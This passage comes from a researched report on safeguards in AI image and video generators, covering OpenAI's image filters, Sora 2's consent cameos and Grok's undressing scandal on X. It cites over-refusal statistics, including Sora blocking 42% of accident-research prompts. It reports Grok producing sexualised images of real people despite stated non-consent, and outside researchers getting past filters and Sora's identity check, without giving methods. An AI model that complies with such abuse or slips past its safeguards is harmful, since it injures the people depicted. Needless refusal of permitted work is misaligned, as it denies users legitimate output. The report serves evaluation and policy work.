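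The trade-off also varied by subject. On the testers' violent, abusive and hateful prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. On erotic prompts the changes were smaller: unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. A company could therefore reasonably use strict chat refusals for sexual requests and looser ones for fictional violence, to avoid refusing a fifth of permitted requests.

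The unsafe rate on the real-world set, around 7%, was higher than the rate on prompts that people had written to cause trouble, and OpenAI did not explain why. OpenAI had drawn the real-world prompts from its safety categories, so the figure does not measure the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules. The set contained only text prompts, so it does not cover edits to uploaded photographs.

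### How much the filters caught in 2026

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Of the 3,112 images generated, 685 broke the rules. The output filter caught 598 of these and the input filter would have stopped another 60, leaving 27 that a user could have seen.

The output filter missed 87 forbidden images, and the input filter caught 60 of them. The input filter caught 77% of all the forbidden images, so it would have caught about 67 of the 87 if the two filters' mistakes had been unrelated. The actual number was close to that, so the filters had few weaknesses in common, and the input filter removed most of the risk that the output filter left.

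OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it makes a picture. Only 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. But the filters missed 58 of these, so their combined recall was 87.5%, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. In both modes, just under 0.9% of all attempts ended in an unsafe picture. One likely explanation for the lower recall is that the better-trained model had already avoided the obvious cases, leaving the filters with the difficult ones.

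OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5, published on September 8, 2026, gives results by subject for two versions of the generator. The figures below are for the version called Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the prompts without a safe result the safeguards blocked.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
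| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column resembles recall, but it may overstate how well the safeguards work, because a blocked prompt counts as a success even if it would have produced a harmless picture.

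The generator itself gave a safe picture for only about one in ten hostile sexual prompts, compared with the great majority of hostile prompts in most categories. Safety therefore depended almost entirely on the blocks, which is fragile because the generator offers little protection if someone finds a way around them. However, the safeguards blocked a larger share in this category than in any other except extremism, and a user who simply repeated prompts like OpenAI's would need more than 130 independent attempts for an even chance of getting an unsafe picture.

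The 0.52% figure is also imprecise. All of the percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that a single picture got through. The true rate for such prompts could then plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new generator and Images 2.0 in the share of unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category.

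Comparing figures from different system cards is riskier still. Images 2.0 produced an unsafe picture in 0.87% of attempts in its own card, but in 1.64% in the card for Images 2.5, where it served as the baseline. OpenAI had used different prompts and a different way of counting, so the generator had not necessarily become worse. The direct comparison shows a lower rate for Images 2.5, at 1.09% against 1.64%, while comparing that 1.09% with the 0.87% from the older card would suggest that safety had declined.

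Neither of the 2026 cards reports over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the improvement came with more refusals of honest users' requests. They also don't give separate results for edits to photographs of real people, although that is the feature OpenAI chose to offer. The sexual category combines real and invented people. Compromising fakes of real people are in a mixed category with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Across that category, 1.64% of prompts produced an unsafe picture.

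None of the three cards gives a misuse rate for ordinary traffic either. OpenAI published a rough one for DALL·E 2 in May 2022 and could presumably produce a better one now, because it monitors ChatGPT's image traffic. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the abuse of real people's photographs rose after March 2025.

### Outside tests of sexual content

Independent researchers have had more success against the filters than OpenAI's percentages suggest. The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that in June 2026 the security company Mindgard got sexualised and violent pictures from ChatGPT and maintained that nude fakes of real people were still possible after OpenAI's fix. In October, other researchers reported a fairly consistent way to get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI,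 Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

These findings are compatible with a 0.52% failure rate. OpenAI ran a fixed list of prompts, while the researchers searched for an approach that nobody had blocked yet and could reuse it once they found it. OpenAI's test is a better guide to what happens when an unskilled user types an obvious request, and the researchers' results are a better guide to what a determined abuser can do, at least until OpenAI blocks the approach. Neither measures how many people have used such methods against someone they know.

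### Public figures and election images

Two tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, give the clearest sign of what changed when OpenAI dropped DALL·E 3's block. In the first, NewsGuard gave DALL·E 20 prompts based on false news stories and got misleading pictures for two of them, or 10%. In October 2026 it tested OpenAI's new generator with false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the generator produced pictures in 80% of cases. The two tests used different prompts, so the increase from 10% to 80% is not an exact measure of the policy's effect. But DALL·E 3 had refused every candidate prompt in the CCDH test, so the change of policy probably accounts for much of the difference.

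OpenAI's figure for unsafe political pictures was 0.35%. It differs from NewsGuard's 80% mostly because the two counted different things. OpenAI's grader checked for violations of OpenAI's rules, whereas NewsGuard looked for pictures that could support a false claim. If the rules permit an embarrassing fake picture of a senator, even a perfect filter will let it through. Recall measures how well a company enforces its own policy, so a company can improve its score by forbidding less.

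Instead of refusing requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, ChatGPT now responds with cartoons, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This is meant to leave room for satire while making the result useless as fake evidence. The approach is sensible because much of the harm in such a picture comes from people mistaking it for a photograph.

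The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested the safeguard that month. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons for the center's election-fraud prompts, although it had sometimes made realistic fakes earlier in the year. OpenAI had also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. In the earlier tests, the slower version would only produce a fake Homeland Security memo if it was marked as fictional, while the faster one supplied an unmarked copy. Of the six image generators in the retest, only one company's had really become safer, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026).

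These results are consistent with NewsGuard's because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of fraud, which OpenAI's new rule covers, while NewsGuard asked for false pictures of candidates, which the rule generally does not cover.

The cartoon safeguard has already failed at least once. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) reported that a first attempt at making such a fake produced a photorealistic picture of a man dumping ballots. It looked a little staged, but was plausible enough that Pearl watermarked it before publication. When a reporter for the technology site CNET tried the feature earlier, ChatGPT produced a cartoon. The different results suggest that the safeguard is inconsistent, though two attempts are too few to establish a failure rate. Google's Gemini refused Pearl's request outright, which would have stopped a satirist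 as well as a fraudster.

OpenAI also marks its pictures with an invisible watermark and with metadata that records their origin. These marks can help expose a fake if somebody checks for them, but they don't prevent anyone from making one. Many people won't check, and asking a chatbot instead is unreliable. Ahmed reported that when the Brennan Center showed chatbots AI-generated images, most of the chatbots failed to recognise the fakes, including some they had made themselves.

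### Fake documents

Better image generators can also make more convincing fake documents, a problem that blocks on people's faces were never meant to address. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that DALL·E 3 had limited ability to make convincing official documents. By spring 2026, a journalist whose account appears in the AI Incident Database could get fake receipts, medical test results and a plausible driving licence from OpenAI's generator with little prompting. Many of the fakes contained small errors, such as the wrong amount of tax. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with stories about European leaders.

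In such cases, the image contains little that an output filter could use to detect misuse. A fake pharmacy receipt looks the same whether it is a prop for a student film or part of an expenses fraud. OpenAI could refuse to generate any realistic receipts, but that would also affect film students, designers and bookkeeping teachers.

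## Sora 2: uploads of people blocked, likeness by consent

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, and Sora, an app for making and sharing ten-second clips with sound. ChatGPT users had been able to edit photographs of other adults for six months, but Sora users could not upload pictures of people. Instead, they could record their own face and voice and decide who else could put them in a video. OpenAI had relied on DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT users to get consent from the people in their pictures, but with Sora 2 it tried to get that consent directly.

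### The launch rules

At launch, Sora 2 rejected all video uploads and any uploaded image that showed a photorealistic person, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also aimed to refuse text prompts for public figures and to block any video of a real person who had not opted in. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes earlier restrictions on face uploads for the first Sora.

These rules differed in strength. The ban on video uploads withheld the feature completely. The ban on photographs of people blocked only some image uploads, but it depended only on detecting a person, which OpenAI's classifier for ChatGPT had done reliably. The rule on text prompts was the weakest because the model could generate some well-known faces without any upload, so a filter had to recognise the request or the result.

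Private people were therefore better protected than famous ones. A video model is unlikely to be able to reproduce a particular schoolgirl's face from its training data alone, so an abuser would have to supply images of her, and OpenAI had blocked the obvious ways of doing that.

OpenAI applied stricter filter settings to users it believed might be under 18. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload or recording, OpenAI also applied tighter limits to every later video based on that material. Some of these limits presumably affected young-looking adults too.

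The rules were stricter for outside developers, who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Flora's *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a notice from a company that built on the model, told customers that the API rejected images with human faces and could not generate real people. The API also had no feature for people to consent to the use of their likeness. In *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer called the API useless without a way to capture "my personal likeness".

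### How consent worked

OpenAI called a recorded likeness a "cameo" and later a "character". To make one, the user faced the phone's camera in a single short session and repeated three numbers shown on the screen, a reviewer wrote in TechRadar's *I tried Sora 2*. The app also told users how to move their heads, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*. Such instructions make it harder to pass off an old video as a live person. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the recording was used to verify identity and capture the likeness, but mentions no passport or other document.

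The owner then chose whether only they, their friends or any Sora user could use the cameo (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When someone with permission made a video, the usual filters checked it, and extra classifiers looked for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud involving a real person. The app also notified the owner, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that owners could see even unpublished drafts, delete any video that included them and withdraw permission at any time.

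The main weakness of this design is that people consented before they knew what they would be shown doing, even when they gave permission to a trusted friend. Deleting a video from the app would not erase copies already downloaded. At first, people who gave permission had almost no control over the content, according to 9to5Mac, so others could show them expressing political views they opposed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a YouTuber who had opened her cameo to everyone appeared in sexualised clips.

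In October OpenAI let people write restrictions on the use of their likeness, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. It later added an optional stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance. These controls made consent more specific, but they were also filters because software had to interpret them. OpenAI did not say how often they failed.

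### What the filters caught

OpenAI tested its output filters with thousands of prompts from red teamers. It ran the prompts through a version of the model built to comply with every request, so the results measure only the filters and not the model's own refusals. The system card gives the shares of unsafe videos blocked and harmless videos allowed. The table also shows the corresponding error rates.

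| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos allowed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.96% | 96.20% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 1.60% | 97.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 0.30% | 94.60% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 4.90% | 97.00% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 4.48% | 98.67% | 1.33% |
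| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 3.18% | 99.11% | 0.89% |

When a real person's likeness was involved, the filters missed less sexual content and wrongly blocked fewer harmless videos. A stricter setting alone can't explain this, because it would have blocked more harmless videos. OpenAI may have used a better classifier for likenesses, or the test videos with likenesses may have been easier to judge.

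If one request in a thousand were abusive, filtering would be better than withholding at the error rates for real people, unless one abusive video did more harm than about 61,000 ordinary videos did good. At the error rates for sexual content without a likeness, the threshold would be about 24,000. But a sexual video of a real person does much more harm than one of an invented person, so the lower error rate for real people doesn't by itself make the feature safe to offer. These thresholds don't account for the input filters, which would have stopped some of the missed videos from being made.

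For self-harm, OpenAI accepted more wrongful blocks so that the filters would miss very little. For political persuasion it did roughly the opposite, accepting more misses to reduce wrongful blocks. As with ChatGPT's image tests, most users probably encountered fewer wrongful blocks than the table suggests.

Sora 2 refused some honest users far more often. *ICAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether video models can predict physical accidents, sent 12,538 requests to the more powerful version of Sora 2, which refused 5,266 (42%). Safety researchers need to show accidents, and a violence filter may block those scenes. The figure shows how much a filter can obstruct legitimate work on a dangerous subject, but it is not an over-refusal rate. The researchers reworded and retried some refused prompts, which could have raised the count, and some requests may have broken OpenAI's rules.

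*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some users found the moderation inconsistent or opaque, and others shared ways around it. Many also discouraged one another from misusing real people's images. The study was not designed to measure how common these attitudes were.

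OpenAI's table has no category for non-sexual fakes of real people or for false news, and these caused most of the public trouble in the weeks after launch.

### The dead and the famous

In the system card, OpenAI promised to block videos of real people who had not consented, with no stated exception for the dead. Users still made many videos of Martin Luther King Jr. The clips showed him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). His daughter, Bernice A. King, objected, and in mid-October OpenAI blocked depictions of him, Fortune (2025) reported.

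OpenAI seems to have allowed videos of historical figures deliberately. In a joint statement with the King estate, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". It also said that families should ultimately have control, and it let other estates request a block.

This replaced consent with an opt-out for dead people, who can't record a cameo. Like ChatGPT's opt-out for public figures, it works only if somebody requests it. Requiring the estate's permission in advance would have protected more families but ruled out many lessons and satires about people whose heirs can't be found or won't agree.

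The rule also failed for some living people. The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in, but users generated videos with his face and voice during the invitation-only launch, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards after talks with Cranston and his union, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. The failure was in the filter, which was meant to block such videos when made without a cameo, rather than in the consent procedure.

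NewsGuard found a similar gap that OpenAI seems to have closed quickly. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, reported that the app produced videos resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on October 10. They tried again with several accounts on October 15 and 16 but could not repeat the result. The app also blocked attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

### Passing the identity check as someone else

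Reality Defender, a company that specialises in detecting deepfakes, said it got past the identity check in Sora 2's consent procedure within 24 hours and succeeded with every likeness it tried, according to *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025). The likenesses were of well-known people, including chief executives and entertainers. The article doesn't give the number of people or attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

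Reality Defender's chief executive said any smart tenth-grader could work out which tools to use, while OpenAI said the researchers had built a sophisticated system. Each company had a commercial interest in its account. The test doesn't show how easily someone could impersonate a private person.

A cameo made by an impostor could do more damage than a single video that slips past a filter. OpenAI's block on public figures exempted people who had made a cameo, so an impostor who passed the check could repeatedly make videos of a face that the app would otherwise refuse. The impostor's account would presumably also receive the notifications and the power to delete videos, leaving the real person unaware of them. The filters for nudity and violence would still apply, but they would not catch a fake video of a chief executive announcing a merger.

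### False news without real faces

Consent rules don't help when a harmful video shows only invented people. Rubinson and Chomnalez asked Sora for a video of each of the 20 most recent claims in NewsGuard's database of false stories, after excluding six about named officials. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 (80%), 11 on the first attempt and five after one or two rewordings. It refused the other four every time. With so few claims, the true rate for stories of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

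The results included videos of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five.

OpenAI relied partly on a visible moving watermark to limit this kind of deception. The testers removed it in about four minutes with a free tool. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters drew millions of views, and many viewers apparently took them for real footage even though they still carried the watermark.

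### Photographs return on the user's word

OpenAI loosened the upload rules in two stages. In October 2025 it began accepting short videos of pets and invented characters, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*. This restored some harmless uses without allowing recordings of real people, provided that the app could distinguish them from the permitted videos.

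The second and much larger change let users turn uploaded photographs of real people into videos. It was in place by March 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users had to attest that they had the consent of everyone pictured and the rights to the image. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still if the photograph showed a child or a young-looking person. The videos always carried a watermark when shared.

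Such a promise is a much weaker safeguard than a cameo. A schoolboy could use a classmate's photograph just by lying, but to make a cameo of her he would have to persuade her to record one or defeat the identity check. The tighter filters would probably stop most nude videos of her, but fewer of those that were humiliating without nudity.

Honest users had good reasons to want to upload photographs of people again. OpenAI mentioned videos of family and friends, and a cameo can't be made for a grandmother who has died or from a group picture taken twenty years ago. But friends could already appear in a video together after making short recordings, so cameos had preserved a large share of the harmless uses at little risk to people who never made one.

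For private people, the consent-based feature was a better compromise than either banning uploads completely or accepting them on the user's word, as long as the identity check worked. It protected famous people much less, because the model could sometimes produce their faces from text alone, and it did not protect viewers from fake news reports. A company copying the design would still need filters for those cases and would need to plan for likely attacks on the identity check.

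How often people misused cameos or photographs is unknown. Neither OpenAI's launch documents nor its March statement gives the number of abuse reports, deleted videos or false identities. The October 2025 incidents show that particular failures were possible, but not whether the consent rule reduced abuse overall.

### The closure

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on March 24, 2026, one day after publishing its statement on photographs. The app and website closed on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI told developers that it would remove the Sora 2 models and the Videos API on September 24, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists no replacement for either.

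OpenAI gave reasons other than safety for the closure. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited the need to focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would work on simulating the world to advance robotics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the decision would free resources for the next generation of models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026).

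Press reports also point to commercial reasons for the closure. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and Disney's planned $1 billion investment collapsed with the closure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Field wrote in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) that the app seemed to have used massive computing power without earning enough to justify it. OpenAI had been expanding the product until days before the announcement, adding longer videos to the API on March 12 and an editor to the app on March 19, according to TechInformed.

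Bad publicity about deepfakes may have made OpenAI less willing to keep Sora, but none of these accounts gives it as a reason for the closure. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI judged consent-based likenesses too dangerous. It ended both abusive and harmless uses of the app, but people who wanted to make fakes could use other video generators. Industry sources told Field that Sora had already fallen behind its competitors.

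## Grok on X: a paywall, a block on some edits and what was generated afterwards

In late December 2025 the social network X gave users a quick way to alter photographs that other people had posted, using Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Within days users were publicly asking Grok to undress women, and in January 2026 X responded with a paywall and then a block on certain edits. Grok's account on X posts its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them, unlike pictures made privately in ChatGPT. Their counts point to a large fall in sexualised pictures on X. But people could still reach Grok's image generator through other routes, where the restrictions were weaker or absent.

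### One-step editing and the restrictions of January

X users could edit a picture by tagging the Grok account in a reply and describing the change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. They could also press a new edit button, which had reached both X's app and its website by December 26, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). X offered users no setting to stop Grok from editing their pictures. People who objected could only ask others, for example in their profiles, not to edit their pictures.

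Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* why this arrangement was unusually dangerous. Making and spreading a fake intimate image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the fake in private, and distributing it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already there, and Grok published the result in the same conversation, so one reply replaced all four steps. AI Forensics, a European group that investigates algorithms, reports in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users didn't need to trick it.

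X's first restriction came on January 8 or 9, depending on the time zone, when the Grok account began telling non-paying users that only subscribers could generate and edit images. The message linked to a $395 annual subscription, according to Burgess in *X didn’t fix Grok’s ‘undressing’ problem*.

On January 14 X announced that its Grok account would no longer allow "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", and gave bikinis as an example. The broadcaster DW reported that this applied to paying users too. X also said it would stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where such pictures were illegal. This second rule covered both the Grok account and the separate Grok tab in X.

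| Date | Restriction | Kind of safeguard | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8–9 | Only subscribers get pictures by tagging the Grok account | Feature withheld from some users | The edit button on X; Grok's own app and website |
| January 14 | The Grok account refuses to edit real people into revealing clothing | Conditional block | Other edits; the Grok tab in many countries; the app and website |
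| January 14 | X refuses pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in some countries | Conditional block limited by location | Other countries; the app and website |

The paywall was a form of withholding because X only had to check whether the account had paid. The January 14 rules were conditional blocks because they depended on software recognising that a picture showed a real person and that the requested clothing was revealing. X did not say whether the software inspects the request, the finished picture or both, or which countries the location rule covered.

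The wording also left unclear whether Grok would refuse to put people into bikinis or refuse to edit a photograph of someone already wearing one. Under the second reading, a family could not remove a stranger from the background of a beach photograph.

### Counting the surge

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the pictures that Grok's account had posted. The account posted 311,762 in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The daily average rose fourteenfold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

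Publicity seems to have set off the surge. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The edit button had already been available for several days, so the feature alone doesn't explain the timing.

Sexualised pictures were common even before the surge. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of the account's pictures from December 25 to January 1, without selecting for content. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), says that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Most of that week fell before Musk's post, so the publicity seems to have increased the number of pictures far more than it changed what they showed.

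There are two larger estimates of the surge. For one, published in the Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 pictures from January 1 to 7, one to detect women and the other to classify pictures as sexual or not. People then checked a selection by hand. The team conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all Grok's pictures in the surge, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

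The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok pictures from December 29 onwards. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of a total of 4.6 million pictures would be about 3 million sexualised pictures.

The Times estimate is lower partly because it counts only women, whereas the center also counted men and children. If women made up 81% of the people in the center's sexualised pictures, as they did in AI Forensics' sample, counting only women would reduce its 65% to about 53% and close roughly half of the gap. The rest probably comes from the Times' caution and the center's broad definition, which, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, included anyone in underwear,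 swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

Neither estimate measures how many pictures were non-consensual. The center did not examine the prompts, so its total includes pictures of invented people made from text alone and any that users requested of themselves. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that many of the edits were unwanted but doesn't show how many.

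The center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives it a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Musk said on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. Both claims can be true, because the center counted children in bikinis as well as any who were naked. Removal was also slow, with 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample still accessible on X on January 15.

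### What the paywall did

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of pictures, but give no figure. AI Forensics' data allow a rough estimate. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the pictures before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If they continued at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, output would have fallen by 78%, from about 490,000 pictures a day to about 108,000, which is still three times the daily average before December 31.

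At first the paywall did not seem to change the kinds of images people made. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, saw the same kinds of prompts and results, "just fewer than before", according to the Daily Dot. A paywall can reduce the abusive share of requests only if abusers are less willing to pay than other users, and Bouchaud's observation gives no sign that they were. Users who did not pay lost the function whether they had tagged Grok to brighten a holiday photograph or to undress a colleague.

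X called the paid limit an extra layer of protection, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X says it will sort of crack down*. This argument has some merit, because payment details can help identify an abuser, and someone who has paid for a year loses money if X bans the account. But X did not ask subscribers why they wanted the tool, so payment was a weak substitute for vetting. The paywall also let X earn money from the people it was supposed to deter, which was the main complaint in 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

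Users could easily avoid the paywall without any technical skill. Kotaku reported The Verge's discovery that non-paying users could still press the edit button on X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that they could also make pictures without a subscription in Grok's standalone app. They mainly lost the ability to tag Grok and have it publish a picture in someone else's thread. That restriction still mattered because public humiliation was a large part of the abuse. Honest users lost fairly little, since they could use the same alternatives.

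The paywall also made outside scrutiny harder. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for sexual images of children, said its analysts could not search behind Grok's paywall and so did not know what subscribers were generating.

### The block on revealing clothing and fading attention

Conger and colleagues found that after January 14 the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block therefore worked against the request that had become notorious, but much less well against similar ones.

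AI Forensics published the only measurement comparing the account's pictures before and after the restrictions using the same method. It found that around half of the pictures from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire. On January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% did.

Most or all of the later pictures came before X announced the block on the evening of January 14, which complicates the explanation for the decline. X may have switched on filters a day or more before the announcement, and AI Forensics interpreted the decline as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

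The paywall is a less convincing explanation for the fall in the share. Subscribers would have to be far less interested in such pictures than everyone else, but Bouchaud had seen the same kinds of results from subscribers just after the paywall began. Fading attention probably contributed, since fashions on social media pass quickly. But about half of the pictures already showed minimal attire in a week that mostly preceded the height of the craze, so a return to the interest of late December would not have brought the share below 10%.

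The total number of pictures is harder to explain. Attention had raised the daily count fourteenfold with no comparable change in the product, so a loss of interest could have lowered it just as much. The paywall began on the last day of the Times' count, and neither Conger and colleagues nor AI Forensics published daily totals for the following weeks.

If the paywall cut the total number of pictures to 22% of its previous level, and the share showing people in minimal attire then fell from 50% to 10%, the number of such pictures would have fallen by about 96%. The paywall would have cut that number by 78%, and the lower share would have cut the remainder by 80%. This rough calculation probably overstates the safeguards' effect, because fading attention may account for part of both declines.

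X could separate the causes with data it already has, by comparing subscribers' requests on the days before and after it switched on the filters. It could also compare countries with and without the location rule, because public interest would probably have faded in both. It has published neither comparison, nor any figure for how often the block refuses edits that its rules allow. Such refusals could affect a shop selling swimwear or a woman editing her own holiday photographs.

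### The routes left open

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in January with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked the chatbot to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. From January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The reporters had warned in 31 of those 45 cases that the person was particularly vulnerable, and had said in 17 that the pictures were meant to degrade the person.

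On January 27 and 28 the reporters ran another 43 prompts and got sexualised images for 29, or 67%. The difference from the earlier round could easily be due to chance, since samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had not changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce a sexualised image of the person 24 times. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it did not respond, returned a generic error or made a picture of somebody else. Some of the failures may have been technical faults, in which case Grok's safeguards stopped fewer requests than the success rates suggest.

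Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined. This is the clearest evidence that xAI could have refused these requests, since three competitors did so while serving large numbers of users. The test was limited because the reporters chose prompts that made the lack of consent obvious and did not ask for full nudity or sex acts. Abusers are unlikely to mention that their victims objected. Still, a system that fails when users state the harm plainly has little chance of catching those who hide it.

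After the block, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok still removed clothing from pictures of him for free in its app, on its website and in the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Only one man ran this test, but it suggests that xAI had concentrated on the abuse that caused the scandal and left a nearly identical kind available.

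The app and website could also produce more explicit material than the public account. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some depicted political figures or people who might have been minors. xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025, and adults could legitimately make sexual pictures of invented people, so the finding doesn't show that most of Grok's private users were abusive.

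That decision made filtering harder, because a service that allows nude pictures of invented adults cannot simply block all nudity. It must also determine whether the person in a picture is real, and software cannot reliably recognise the face of a private individual it has never seen. xAI could avoid much of the problem by refusing to sexualise anyone in an uploaded photograph. This would also stop people from sexualising photographs of themselves, but it would protect private individuals much better than trying to identify them.

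### What got through on X in February and March

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, made the most careful measurement of abuse after the restrictions. X declined their request for research data, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times from February 19 to March 27, 2026. They collected just over 2 million conversations and kept the 51,477 in which Grok generated an image. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

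The researchers then used an AI model to find conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, so more than four in ten flags were false alarms. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. The researchers therefore estimate that between 2.94% and 3.05% of image conversations produced non-consensual intimate imagery.

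The true share could be somewhat different. A single annotator made the final decisions, to limit how many people had to look at disturbing pictures. What counts as intimate is also partly a matter of judgement. Some of the 1,436 conversations with missing images may have been abusive ones that users or moderators had deleted. If all of them were abusive, the share would be 5.8%. The sample also leaves out everything people made privately.

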